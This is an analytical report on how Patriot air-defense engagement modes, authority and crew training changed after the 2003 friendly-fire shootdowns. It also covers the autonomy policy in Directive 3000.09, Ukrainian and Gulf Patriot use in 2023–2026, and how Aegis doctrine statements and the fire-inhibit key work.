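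The same arithmetic shows how hard it is to solve the problem with better software alone. Suppose the Army wanted no more than one engagement in 100 to be wrongful in a war like that of 2003. With nine real missiles, Patriot could make an average of only 0.09 wrongful shots, or one per 450,000 sorties or so. The whole system would have to be 22 times less likely to shoot at a friendly aircraft than it was in 2003.

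The count of 11 engagements also leaves out the false tracks that crews ignored. The day after White's death, Echo Battery's operators refused to follow the display and held fire on 15 missile symbols. If they had fired at all of them, 65 percent of engagements (17 of 26) would have been wrongful, instead of 18 percent.

### Authority moves to the Air Force

The Air Force, which controls Patriot units, made the most drastic change while the war was still on. After the second shootdown, Hawley writes, it barred them from firing, even in self-defense, without specific permission from the Air Force controller.

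The rule moved the decision to fire from the crews to someone with a wider view. An Air Force controller may have airborne radar data, flight schedules and a radio link to the pilots. Under this rule, the crew in the Tornado case would have had to radio its request through a neighboring battery. The aircraft would probably have survived because of the delay, but a real anti-radiation missile would have kept approaching during it.

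Hawley thought the rule was impractical against ballistic missiles and effectively took Patriot "out of the fight". In the worked example at the start, the crew had 20 seconds to decide. If describing the track over the radio took ten seconds and getting an answer took another ten, no time would be left. Nobody learned how the rule worked in practice, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot had to stop. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

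The controller's approval is also only as reliable as the information behind it. White's jet appeared as a ballistic missile and two batteries had reported it, so a controller who heard only that would have had the same reasons to approve the shot as the battalion did. Changing who has engagement authority does not change the engagement mode, so an order to wait for the Air Force works only if the crew also sets the equipment to wait.

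### Consent at the console, and a new battalion post

Weapon Safe, the control that replaced launcher standby, does that. Hawley, in Armed Forces Journal, calls it "a step back from fully automated engagement operations." Of the hardware changes, it most clearly returned a decision to the operators, though it does not improve the evidence they use to make that decision.

The Army also tried moving the decision to fire up to the battalion, reasoning that two people in a van could no longer run an air battle. Hawley describes a plan for a Fire Coordination Center in the battalion's command post, modeled on the combat information center of an Aegis cruiser. If the center worked, soldiers would fire the missiles from there instead of from the old pairing of battery and battalion shelters.

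The center had to add enough awareness to make decisions more accurate, and do so in time. Hawley puts the time available in the Tornado engagement at less than 10 seconds, far below the British board's figure of one minute. Even with a minute available, each extra person in the chain uses up seconds.

The 2003 record also gives reason for caution about relying on battalion oversight. The order that led to White's death came from a battalion, where the director had several batteries' reports to compare. The additional people and screens did not help because they all showed or repeated the same wrong label. A battalion center would need other sources of information to do better. Hawley later wrote that the Army had modified the chain of command "to provide additional oversight of engagement decision-making", but did not describe the change in detail.

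### Training crews to question the system

According to Hawley, perhaps the most important change was that the Army accepted that Patriot can be wrong. Trainees now practice on incidents like those of 2003, and instructors encourage them to query the system to confirm or disprove its classification.

Of the changes, this one comes closest to giving operators more judgment. It would probably have helped in the case of White's jet, as Alpha Battery's restraint that night suggests. It would have helped less with the Tornado, whose descent resembled that of the missile the computer had mistaken it for.

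Hawley and Mares warned that adding the anomalies of 2003 to training scenarios would not be enough, since the next war would bring different ones. They wanted crews to expect errors in general, without trusting the system blindly or distrusting it entirely. Their manual for battalion commanders recommends scenarios with clear standards, qualified instructors and specific feedback after each run. It builds on an existing program in one Patriot battalion that took crews through 12 stages, from basic to advanced skills.

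The laboratory also built a demonstration course, taught by experienced soldiers to participants from an operational unit. According to Armed Forces Journal, the course met its goals, and units can now obtain the extra training equipment. But the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which Hawley's team considered the most important part. Under personnel rules, people still moved on before they had mastered the job. In 2017 Hawley reported that training was not substantially longer and that most of the changes were additions to the old courses.

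### Software and IFF

Better classification software moves judgment from the battery to the engineers who write the criteria. This can be an improvement, because operators cannot be misled by a false label they never see, and the British board had blamed overly broad criteria for classifying targets as anti-radiation missiles. But the remaining errors are rarer and more surprising, and crews get less practice catching them.

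The computer mistook the Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, and the criteria for identifying such missiles are hard to check. DOT&E's *Patriot*, a chapter in the Pentagon test office's report for fiscal year 2016, records that the Army had planned a flight test against an anti-radiation missile but deferred it to 2021 because it had no suitable target. Thirteen years after the accident, DOT&E was still asking for the test to validate the models and simulations.

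The same report covers a new version of Patriot's software, Post-Deployment Build 8, which was meant to improve identification and reduce false tracks. In ground tests in 2015, with mostly simulated targets, the system sometimes misclassified targets and sometimes selected the wrong interceptor, such as a PAC-3 for a threat aircraft.

Build 8 was meant to improve Patriot's use of Mode 5, the IFF mode that succeeded Mode 4, but in the tests it queried aircraft too often and performed worse than the previous build. The Army briefing of 2003 had described transponders that became jammed because too many radars were querying them. A battery that queries too often could therefore help cause a missing reply, which then counts against the aircraft. The Army changed the software and planned to check the fix in the next round of testing.

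IFF gives the operator better evidence, but the operator still makes the decision. The Defense Science Board also wanted safe corridors for returning aircraft, a second protection that does not depend on a transponder. Corridors shift part of the judgment to airspace planners. They would not have been enough in 2003 either, since the Tornado followed its published return route.

### The same errors in later tests

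The Army tested an earlier software version, Build 6, with a Patriot unit in 2006, partly to correct the failings of 2003. Hawley's team watched the unit prepare. Soldiers completed the scheduled training events but did not reach the required standard. Hawley reports that simulated fratricides were "still all-too-frequent" during the test, as were the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped or wrongly matched tracks and lost network links.

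Because the unit was poorly trained, the errors might have come from the new software, the crews, or the way the two worked together. Hawley treats the result as evidence about the software and crews together, because the Army would field them together. The Army Evaluation Center concluded that the new build demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard prepared them for. Even so, the request to release the software mostly left out the human problems. Testers had classified soldiers' performance as a support issue, separate from the performance of the system.

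DOT&E continued to find training inadequate for complex engagements in the tests of Build 6, Build 6.5 and Build 7. In 2016 it counted 15 of its 23 earlier recommendations as satisfactorily addressed. Those still open included better training, test units with a realistic spread of skill, unannounced target launches, and exercises with large numbers of different aircraft. Carrying these out would recreate most of the conditions of 2003 in tests and exercises.

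In six flight tests the same year, Patriot intercepted all nine targets, though one cruise missile required a second shot. The tests show that the interceptors work, but not whether a crew would hold fire on a friendly jet displayed with a ballistic missile's symbol, because the targets included no such jet.

In 2017, Hawley concluded that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in operational tests, especially when events did not follow the script. He placed Patriot on a "dangerous middle ground", too automated for its crews to stay in practice and too unreliable to run without them. He considered it, in many respects, "an unreasonable performance expectation" to ask people to supervise such a system reliably. He still accepted the automatic mode for mass missile attacks, but he wanted users to accept that the system can fail, crews to have real expertise, and designers to be able to change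 the system after seeing people use a prototype.

Patriot shot down no friendly aircraft in Iraq after the changes, but this is weak evidence that they worked because Hawley records no further Patriot launches in that campaign. The test results are better evidence and support Hawley's view, though they come from a small number of exercises and stop in 2016. Later combat in Ukraine and the Gulf has tested the crews much harder.

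### The Integrated Battle Command System

The Army's most ambitious effort to keep batteries from being isolated is the Integrated Battle Command System, a network that lets launchers use data from radars other than their own. DOT&E describes early flight tests of the system. In November 2015, a Patriot interceptor destroyed a low-flying cruise missile using data from a distant Sentinel, a smaller air defense radar, relayed through the system's control center. In April 2016, a second test brought down a ballistic missile and a cruise missile.

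A crew connected to such a network would have had far more information than the crew that shot down the Tornado, because it could have compared its own radar's track with data on the same aircraft from a radar in another location. In a case like White's, a second radar detecting an aircraft and no missile would have been stronger evidence than a second report of the same symbol.

The benefit depends on how the network combines the radars' reports. If it shows the crew a single merged track, one radar's wrong label can appear on every screen without any sign that another radar disagreed. Showing the disagreement gives an operator a reason to wait. A battery that loses its network connection is in the same position as the one in Kuwait, except that its crew has grown used to better information.

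The trials involved few targets in uncrowded airspace. Command arrangements were still an issue a decade later. In August 2026, Aviation Week's *U.S. Army Needs New Strategy, Improved Command For Air Defenses* reported that the Army was rethinking its strategy because of lessons from the Middle East and other conflicts.

### Directive 3000.09

The changes described so far apply only to Patriot. The Pentagon's general policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator."

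Patriot in automatic mode fits that definition, even with a crew watching, and Patriot in semi-automatic mode does not. Changing a setting can therefore move the same battery from one category to the other. In July 2026, Tan wrote in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Systems with a mode switch make agreement harder.

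The directive requires senior officials to review autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts defenses that operators supervise and that protect manned bases, ships or vehicles from attacks too fast or too numerous for operators to handle, as long as the targets are not people. A Patriot battery on automatic at an airfield seems to qualify. A battery covering troops on the move, as near Karbala, is a less obvious case, since a column on the road is not a base in the usual sense. The exemption also depends on what the defender intends to shoot at, and the crews in 2003 believed they were firing at missiles.

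Few weapons, if any, have gone through the review. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a Pentagon spokesperson's 2019 statement that no weapon had yet been required to do so, and objects that officials can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". According to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, the defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to report each waiver to the congressional defense committees, with its reasons and expected duration.

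The part of the directive relevant to mode confusion concerns the console. According to AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in a database of AI policy, operators must be able to understand the interface readily, see the system's status, follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and step in if a weapon behaves in unintended ways. The directive lists failures of human-machine interaction and degraded communications among the causes of unintended engagements, and both played a part in 2003.

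How much this rule would have helped White depends on how strictly it is read. A light that shows "automatic" is feedback on the system's status, so a contractor could fairly claim to have met the rule. But the battalion director needed to know that an order about launchers would fire a missile, and a procedure that hides that consequence is hardly clear. On the stricter reading, the Patriot of 2003 would not have met the rule, nor would any console where the effect of a switch depends on a mode that the person giving the order cannot see.

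The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, judged that the revision clarified the policy without changing it much. A larger revision may follow. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue an update and ordered annual reviews after that. President Trump signed the memorandum on June 5, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, so the update was due in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

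The memorandum hints at the direction of the new directive. It calls for military AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and take corrective action. This describes a crew that watches and intervenes in automatic mode, and it does not require anyone to approve a shot. However, the definition covers AI systems in general, and the new directive could still set a stricter rule for weapons.

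Congress was working on its own version at the same time, a Senate bill that would write parts of the directive into law, including a duty to report incidents with autonomous weapons. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported in June 2026 that the bill did not explain what human judgment would consist of. Patriot operated for years under an undefined rule of "positive human control", which suggests that human judgment is worth defining in the bill.

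## Patriot crews in Ukraine and the Gulf, 2023 to 2026

US Patriot units engaged 11 targets in the whole 2003 campaign. *How US Patriot Defences Are Reducing 'Unstoppable' Russian Missiles to Shrapnel* (Tucker, 2023) quotes a Ukrainian air defense colonel as saying that his forces had fired 150 to 160 Patriot missiles in a month, which he equated with a year's production. The American changes after 2003 were mostly meant to prevent wrongful shots, but Ukrainian crews have had to worry at least as much about running out of missiles.

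Ukraine received roughly 600 Patriot interceptors over four years of war, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Received Only About 600 Patriot Interceptor Missiles During War*. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, the US and its allies reportedly launched more than 800 in four days. By mid-April, Ukrainian air force spokesman Colonel Yurii Ihnat had confirmed that stocks were critically low, and crews were rationing missiles during attacks, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's Patriot crews are rationing missiles mid-attack* (2026).

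### How Ukrainian crews set the system

The best-supported claim concerns how many missiles crews fire at each target. In April 2026 Ukraine's western air command released a video of a Patriot unit that defends energy facilities. Its commander, whom *One missile per target* (Konyk, 2026) identifies only as Oleksandr, said that firing doctrine calls for two to four interceptors against some difficult targets, but "we destroy them with a single one" (Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Air Force*, 2026). His account is firsthand, but his own command released it.

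The evidence that crews left automatic mode is less direct. Yehor Cherniev, deputy head of the Ukrainian parliament's national security committee, told Business Insider that crews were working in a more manual mode, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukrainian military adopts new tactics for Patriot systems, report says* (2026). Cherniev does not operate a battery himself. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine rewrote the Patriot playbook* (2026) relays a New York Times finding, based on interviews with air defense commanders, that crews switched to manual to avoid wasting interceptors on cheap drones. According to Kyiv Post's summary of a March 2026 report in The Times, operators facing newer Russian ballistic missiles often disable automatic targeting and wait until the last possible moment to fire.

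A few months earlier, in October 2025, Ihnat had said instead that Patriot "operates in automatic mode when engaging ballistic missiles" (quoted in Tyshchenko 2025, *Ukraine's Air Force explains why Patriot systems have become less effective*). He repeated this in November.

The accounts can be reconciled in several ways. Crews may have changed their practice over the winter as stocks shrank. They may keep ballistic missiles on automatic and approve shots at everything else. US crews could apparently divide targets this way in 2003, and the division fits The New York Times' explanation. A third possibility is that Ihnat was not referring to the engagement mode. He was explaining that a missile that swerves on its way down is hard to hit because the computer struggles to predict the meeting point, and the computer makes that prediction in both modes.

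"Manual" is used just as loosely. As in most news reports on Patriot, it probably means semi-automatic here, and one account by 112.ua, a Ukrainian news site, calls the Ukrainian method "manual or semi-automatic". Some speakers may mean only that a person decides which targets to use a missile on. It is fairly well established that Ukrainian crews do this for drones, but much less certain whether they usually approve each shot at a ballistic missile.

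### How mode and firing method use up missiles

Some commentators treat the mode and the number of missiles as one setting. Ivan Stupak, a former officer of Ukraine's security service, told RBC-Ukraine in July 2026 that the systems fire two missiles on automatic and that crews had switched to manual, with one. In principle these are separate choices, since an operator can approve two missiles as easily as one. Interceptor use is the product of both:

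missiles used = targets engaged × missiles per target.

The mode mostly affects the first number, and the firing method determines the second. A hypothetical raid might consist of 40 drones, five cruise missiles and five ballistic missiles, all eligible targets within reach of one battery.

| Who chooses the targets | Missiles per target | Targets engaged | Missiles used |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computer, taking every eligible target | 2 | 50 | 100 |
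| The computer, taking every eligible target | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| An operator, taking only ballistic missiles | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| An operator, taking only ballistic missiles | 1 | 5 | 5 |

In a mixed raid, nearly all the saving comes from leaving the drones to machine guns and interceptor drones. If Russia fired only ballistic missiles, the firing method would matter more.

A crew could get much of this saving in automatic mode by restricting it to ballistic missiles. That restriction does not help a crew with six interceptors left and ten ballistic missiles coming. Someone then has to decide whether a power station matters more than a warehouse, and how many interceptors to keep for a second wave. Patriot's published target-ranking rules do not account for what the crew may need an hour later. Stupak described operators making that judgment themselves by estimating the value of each target.

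The case for single shots is also arithmetical. If each interceptor has a chance *p* of hitting and misses are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* interceptors hits is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* set at 60 percent for illustration, a crew with 24 missiles gets these results:

| Missiles per target | Chance of stopping each target | Targets it can engage | Expected number stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
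| 1 | 60% | 24 | 14.4 |
| 2 | 84% | 12 | 10.1 |
| 4 | 97% | 6 | 5.8 |

When there are more targets than missiles, firing one missile per target stops the most targets. When only six targets are coming and the next delivery of missiles is certain, firing four at each target is better, because single shots would let two or three through.

Patriot crews often don't have time to fire one interceptor at a ballistic missile, see whether it hits, and fire again only if it misses. In the earlier worked example, the last interceptor had to launch within 30 seconds of the radar first detecting the missile. An interceptor launched as soon as the track was firm would meet the missile at 35 seconds, so the crew would learn of a miss five seconds too late to fire again. It therefore has to choose between one interceptor and two at the start. In *How Ukraine Uses One Patriot Missile Per Target to Stop Russian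 Ballistics*, Litnarovych and Frolova rightly call single shots a high-risk tactic for this reason. Waiting until the last moment, as The Times described, gives a crew more time to see where a swerving missile is going, but it also removes any chance of a second shot.

Ukraine had too few interceptors to fire two at every missile. Russia fired 521 ballistic missiles at Ukraine in roughly the first half of 2026, according to New York Times data that Euromaidan Press cites. Firing two interceptors at each would have taken 1,042, well over the number Ukraine had received since the invasion began.

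### Workload, exposure and missed missiles

Dmytro, a Patriot operator in Kyiv, was in the crew that shot down the first Kinzhal, a Russian air-launched ballistic missile, in May 2023. Nearly two years later, he described the work in hromadske's *10 seconds to destroy a missile*. After a warning, his crew has at most ten seconds to get ready to engage, and it sometimes launches as soon as the system locks on. "You've got maybe one second to think," he said.

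An operator can press a switch in one second but needs far longer to question a classification. Bertuccelli's fastest crew took ten seconds just to confirm a track. Against ballistic missiles, semi-automatic mode may therefore involve little more human judgment than automatic mode, and the important choices come earlier. For example, well before the shortage of 2026, Dmytro's unit had a rule that other forces deal with Shaheds, the Iranian-designed attack drones.

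Combined attacks are harder still, because drones, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles arrive from several directions at once and the crew has to sort them. A Patriot radar covers a sector of about 90 degrees, and Dmytro allowed himself five seconds to turn it. He worked 24-hour shifts with a day off between them, but he often lost the day off to further attacks. It took him about a year to feel confident, and real missiles were faster than those on the American simulators he had trained on. A crew that relies on the operator to pick targets needs people like him at every console, and the US Army's training system had struggled to provide them.

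Operators also have to stay at the console while under attack. RBC-Ukraine reported that Russia fired anti-radiation missiles, ballistic missiles and more than 150 drones in an attack in July 2026. Every anti-radiation missile label on a Patriot screen in 2003 was false, but some are correct in Ukraine, so crews there have more reason to fire on a track with that label and more reason to want to leave the console.

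Ukrainian crews reduce the danger by moving after they fire and setting out decoys that cost about $30,000 each. The US Army is trying to protect people at the console. Aviation Week's *U.S. Army's Air Defense Focus Shifts* (2026) describes cables up to three times longer, so that one hit does less damage, and a control station that can sit on the ground with cover built around it. If these changes work, a crew under attack will have less need to choose between staying safe and watching the screen.

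It is difficult to measure how many more missiles crews miss by firing single shots. Ukraine shot down 164 of the 521 ballistic missiles, or 31 percent, but that is not the hit rate of single shots, because many of the missiles fell where no Patriot could reach them or where the launchers were empty. The tactic also cannot explain every fall in the rate. Tyshchenko reports a drop from 37 percent in August 2025 to 6 percent in September, months before Ukrainian officers publicized single shots, and Ihnat blamed missiles that maneuvered and came from several directions.

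By July 2026 the choice of mode hardly mattered around Kyiv. "We have nothing to use against ballistic missiles," Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defense minister, said in the Kyiv Independent's *'We have nothing to use'* (2026).

Late or missing warnings can also use up the interceptors that crews save by firing carefully. *Patriot batteries struggle to down Russian ballistic missiles without U.S. alerts* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) reports that Ukraine received no American launch warnings during ballistic strikes on 12 and 13 October 2026. Valerii Romanenko, a Ukrainian aviation expert, told the outlet that warnings let crews point the radar in the right direction beforehand, and that without them crews fire more interceptors for each missile they stop.

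### What Ukrainian advisers said about Gulf crews

About 200 Ukrainian specialists went to Kuwait, Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia in early 2026 to advise on drones and missiles. The claims about how Gulf crews fire come mainly from one report in The Times, which RUSI's *Lessons US and Gulf could learn from Ukraine's air defence warriors* (2026) lists under 19 March.

According to Kyiv Post's summary, an unnamed senior Ukrainian air force officer was "astonished" by reports that Gulf air defenses were firing as many as eight Patriot missiles at a single target, including cheap drones. He may not have seen this himself. The claim became firmer in 112.ua's version, which said advisers were seeing the practice firsthand. In August, Robert Hamilton, a retired US Army colonel, told Nawaz and Vela of PBS that some Gulf allies had fired four to eight interceptors at a single Iranian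 ballistic missile. He also called the Ukrainian specialists' remarks the only really good evidence on the subject. These accounts are not independent, and together they are not much stronger evidence than the first alone.

The claim about automatic mode is even weaker. Kyiv Post reports that unnamed analysts suggested Gulf crews "often" leave their systems on automatic while they take cover. Khomenko (2026) summarizes the same Times report in *Eight Missile For One Drone?* but attributes the concern to the Ukrainians and writes "sometimes". So it is unclear who observed the practice and how common it was.

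It is at least plausible that crews left the console unattended, since a US crew reportedly did so in 2003 before an American F-16 fired on its battery. If nobody is at the console, nobody can use Patriot's operator override time to stop a mistaken engagement, and automatic mode runs without the human supervision that is supposed to justify it.

Automatic mode would not by itself explain eight missiles per target. Even 112.ua's *Ukraine Masters One-Missile Target Elimination with Patriot Systems* puts automatic operation at two to three. Perhaps several batteries fired at the same target without coordinating, or commanders with full magazines chose a larger salvo. "Up to eight" is also a maximum, so the usual number may have been lower. The first 800 missiles would have covered 100 targets at eight each, or 400 at two each. Nobody has published the number of targets engaged, which would show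 the average number of missiles fired at each.

Firing more than two interceptors at one missile can be justified. With the same 60 percent chance of a hit and a price of $4 million each, a third and fourth interceptor cost $8 million and raise the chance of a hit by 13 percentage points. On money alone, that is worthwhile if the incoming missile would do more than about $60 million in damage. Going from four to eight costs another $16 million and adds 2.5 points, so the damage would have to exceed $640 million. A $70,000 drone with a small warhead would do far less damage than either amount.

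Neither Kyiv Post nor Khomenko quotes a Gulf commander in reply. The American responses are mostly about other questions. President Trump said the United States did not need Ukraine's help with drones. The Pentagon said it still had a deep arsenal, in answer to an estimate in Associated Press' *Why Russia's ballistic missiles are increasingly getting through Ukrainian defenses* (2026) that the US Patriot stock had fallen by at least 65 percent. Chief Warrant Officer Noel Del Real, of the US command responsible for air defense in the Middle East, was describing American crews when he told Aviation Week that his soldiers know they are the enemy's top target and go into a "high-vigilance, high-focus mode". Hamilton came closest to defending the Gulf crews, saying they had larger stocks and less experience than the Ukrainians.

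### Three F-15Es over Kuwait

On the morning of 2 March 2026 (still 1 March in Washington), three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss to "Kuwaiti air defenses". Because Patriot batteries had fired on friendly jets in 2003, a reader could easily assume that one had done so again.

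According to Ryan's later report, *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, people familiar with the incident told Air & Space Forces Magazine and The Wall Street Journal that a Kuwaiti fighter was probably responsible. They said one F/A-18 may have fired all three missiles while Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. CENTCOM's phrase did not specify whether the missiles came from the ground or the air. The command said the cause was under investigation and declined to comment on the later reports, so the fighter explanation is the most likely one but not an official finding.

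The correction matters because the Ukrainian officer quoted in The Times had called the shootdown "clear negligence", and summaries placed his remark next to the claims about Patriot. He may be right about negligence, but if a pilot fired the missiles, the incident is not evidence about Patriot crews or their engagement modes.

### The Ukrainian F-16 lost in August 2024

Ukraine lost one of its first F-16s and the pilot, Oleksii Mes, on 26 August 2024 while he was helping to defend against a large Russian missile and drone attack. Mariana Bezuhla, a member of the Ukrainian parliament, wrote a few days later that a Patriot had shot down the jet because units had failed to coordinate. President Volodymyr Zelensky dismissed the commander of the air force on 30 August without publicly blaming him for the loss.

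The military opened an inquiry, but it is unclear what it concluded. Bezuhla published no evidence that others could check, so Patriot fire remains only a possibility. There is also no public account of which mode any battery was in that morning.

The setting resembles the one that Hawley thought Patriot's automatic rules handled badly, because an F-16 hunting cruise missiles flies close to them, in the same direction and in a crowded sky. Semi-automatic mode would have given an operator the chance to refuse a shot at the F-16, but the operator would have needed to know where the aircraft was.

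## Aegis and its rules written in advance

A Patriot crew that wants to save interceptors for ballistic missiles can give its computer only a few broad instructions, while a crew on an Aegis ship can write its own rules. For example, the Aegis crew can let the system fire without approval at fast objects flying low from one direction, and require its approval for every other shot.

Aegis entered service in 1983 on the cruiser USS *Ticonderoga*. The U.S. Navy fact sheet *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) lists 84 ships that carry the system. The radar can search for targets, track them and guide missiles at the same time, and it can follow more than 100 targets. A computer called Command and Decision directs the radar and weapons according to rules that the Navy calls doctrine.

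Each doctrine statement pairs a set of conditions with an action. The training text *Fire Control Systems* describes the statements as "automatic actions for targets meeting specific conditions". Some control the radar or the weapons computers rather than firing. Crews enter the statements by hand, according to *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for technical manuals. The specification also lists the factors combat systems use to judge a threat: its position relative to the defended zone, identity, course, speed and altitude.

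### A rule for a fast, low contact

Suppose that a destroyer expects an attack from a coast to its east. Its crew enters a rule for any contact that

- flies faster than 200 metres per second and lower than 100 metres,
- is within 25 km, on a bearing between 040 and 100 degrees, and closing on the ship, and
- does not have a friendly identity.

All of these values are invented. The action can be either to recommend a shot or to launch.

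| Contact | Meets the rule? | If the action is to recommend | If the action is to launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-ship missile from the east, 800 m/s, 5 m above the water | Yes | An operator must approve in time | The system fires |
| Friendly jet from the east with a dead transponder, 230 m/s, 90 m up | Yes, once within 25 km | An operator can refuse | The system fires unless someone stops it |
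| Attack drone from the east, 50 m/s | No | Nothing happens | Nothing happens |
| The same missile from the south | No | Nothing happens | Nothing happens |

The choice of action makes no difference in the last two rows. The crew has to notice those threats and deal with them without the rule.

For the missile from the east, the problem is time. If the ship's radar is 15 metres above the water, the curve of the earth hides the missile until it is about 25 km away. Suppose the ship must hit it at least 5 km out, and use the earlier assumptions of 10 seconds for tracking and an interceptor that averages 1,000 metres per second. The time left for a decision is

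(25 km − 5 km) ÷ 0.8 km/s − 5 s − 10 s = 10 seconds.

A slower missile, at 250 metres per second, would leave 65 seconds.

The jet flies higher, so the radar can detect it from about 55 km. The crew can track it for more than two minutes before it comes within 25 km, and the system does nothing during that time. If the rule's action is to launch, an interceptor leaves as soon as the jet crosses the 25 km line and reaches it about 20 seconds later. The crew could use the two minutes to identify the jet, but only if they realized that the rule was about to apply to it.

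Raising the minimum speed to 300 metres per second would exclude the jet, but also the slower missile. Lowering the ceiling to 30 metres would exclude the jet and still cover both missiles, provided that friendly pilots stay above that height and the enemy has no missile that dives from higher up, so the crew has to know both things to write the rule well.

### The settings and their names

*Army of None* describes four engagement settings. Scharre learned about them from Captain Pete Galluch, who commanded the Navy's Aegis training center in Dahlgren, Virginia. A "firing solution" is the calculation that a missile needs to hit its target.

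| Setting | What the system does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks the contact | Directs each engagement and fires |
| Semi-Auto | Works out part of the firing solution | Decides and fires |
| Auto SM | Automates more of the process | Takes a positive action to fire |
| Auto-Special | Fires at threats that meet the statement | Can step in to stop it |

Only Auto-Special is an automatic mode in the sense used for Patriot and Phalanx. Auto SM is semi-automatic despite its name, so anyone who hears only "auto" over an internal circuit could easily mistake it for an automatic mode.

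Each statement has its own setting, so a ship can use several settings at once. One statement might apply Auto SM to aircraft while another applies Auto-Special to cruise missiles, which give less warning. Crews also group statements into packages. Galluch distinguished "non-saturation" packages, for when the crew can examine each threat, from "saturation" packages, for attacks with more missiles than the crew can handle.

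Singer (2009), in *In the Loop?*, lists the modes differently, as Semi-Automatic, Automatic Special, Automatic and Casualty. In his account, people set the priorities in Automatic Special and the computer decides how to carry them out. In Casualty, the system does whatever it calculates will keep the ship from being hit. He leaves out manual mode and gives no source for the list.

Scharre's list is more reliable because he names his source and watched sailors use the settings. In the Navy, "casualty" often means an equipment failure, and the manual specification lists "combat system casualties" separately from automatic and semi-automatic modes. Singer's fourth mode may therefore be a misunderstanding of this term, though the names could also have changed between software versions.

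Galluch's team demonstrated the settings in a simulator. A manual shot took well under a minute, and Semi-Auto took less than half as long. With Auto-Special, Scharre counted "only a handful of heartbeats" before the missiles launched. In the invented example, a practiced crew with 65 seconds to decide could therefore fire manually at a single slow missile. Against the fast missile, with only 10 seconds to decide, Auto-Special would be the safer choice. The demonstration probably understates the time a crew needs at sea, because the sailors knew that each simulated contact was a target and did not have to identify it.

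### The key that blocks every launch

Activating a statement is not enough to fire a missile, because Aegis ships also have a key-operated Fire Inhibit Switch. With the key inserted, a red light comes on. When the tactical action officer turns the key to the right, the light turns green and the weapons are live. If the light is red or the key is out, no voltage can reach the weapons, even if the software issues a firing command.

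During the Auto-Special demonstration, the officer kept the key at red until Galluch ordered him to turn it, and turned it back as soon as the missiles had launched. In another run, the crew pressed a button to destroy its own missile in flight. Scharre had expected the sailors to sit back and let the machine work, but concluded that they did not trust it enough to do so.

The switch is a stronger safeguard than a software setting because a programming error cannot override it. In the demonstration, however, turning the key also triggered the launch, because the simulated threat was already on the screen when Galluch ordered the key to green. The order to ready the launchers had the same effect on the Patriot batteries that shot down Nathan White's F/A-18. An officer who wrongly believed that the active statement was Semi-Auto could cause a launch by turning the key to green while expecting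 only a recommendation.

The mistake is less likely on an Aegis ship. A key that enables every weapon on board is hard to confuse with a routine readiness control, and the people who activate the rules work in the same room as the officer who holds the key. In 2003 the order came from a shelter some distance from the batteries that received it. The drawback is that the switch is all or nothing, so at red it also blocks shots the crew wants.

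Other settings can obscure whether a ship is ready to fire. The Federation of American Scientists' *Weapon Posture 1*, a training slide for Navy ships in general, describes a posture in which a fire control system may be on "auto engage" at the commander's discretion. A note adds that the crew cannot fire any weapon in that posture without taking further action. A sailor who saw "auto engage" on a console might reasonably think the ship was defending itself when it was not.

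### Who writes and activates the rules

Work on the rules starts months before a ship deploys. A doctrine review board of the officers and senior enlisted sailors who work on Aegis studies the expected missions, intelligence and region, then recommends statements to the captain, who approves them. A destroyer bound for the Western Pacific may carry different statements from one bound for the Persian Gulf, because Chinese and Iranian missiles differ.

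When the ship arrives, the crew first tests the statements with the key at red to see whether anything in the area, such as ordinary air traffic, would cause the system to fire in peacetime. The crew also checks how grouped statements overlap.

Such a test can catch common problems but will usually miss rare ones. Suppose harmless aircraft that would trigger the rule pass at random, once every 30 days on average. A three-day test would miss them about 90 percent of the time. The test also takes place in peacetime traffic, while the rule matters most during a war, when airliners may have left and damaged friendly jets may be flying home.

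Only the captain may activate a weapons doctrine statement. The captain can delegate that authority to the tactical action officer on watch, but only in writing, as part of the ship's official orders. Galluch had 18 years of experience and had served on three other Aegis ships when he took command of USS *Ramage*. A second lieutenant just out of training made the decision in the Tornado shootdown.

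In Galluch's account, the default mode is manual with no statement active. He was comfortable sailing in the Gulf that way for months, as long as the statements were tested and ready, because activating them takes seconds. That default protects friendly aircraft, but it depends on somebody recognizing an attack early enough to change it, which USS *Stark*'s crew did not do. Against the fast missile in the example, activating a statement would use up much of the 10 seconds that remain.

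### Judgment hours before the shot

The captain and the review board decide in advance what kinds of contact an Auto-Special statement should fire on. The operator at the console can still keep the key at red or destroy the missile in flight, but does not have to decide that a particular contact is hostile. Galluch insisted that there is still "a conscious decision to fire a weapon", but that decision is about a kind of target, and it may be that nobody has considered the specific object the missile hits.

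Navies call the operator's remaining role command by veto or command by negation. *Mission Command at Sea and Command by Veto*, an article in an Australian Army journal, traces it to radar, combat computers and guided weapons, which gave commanders more information and less time to act on it.
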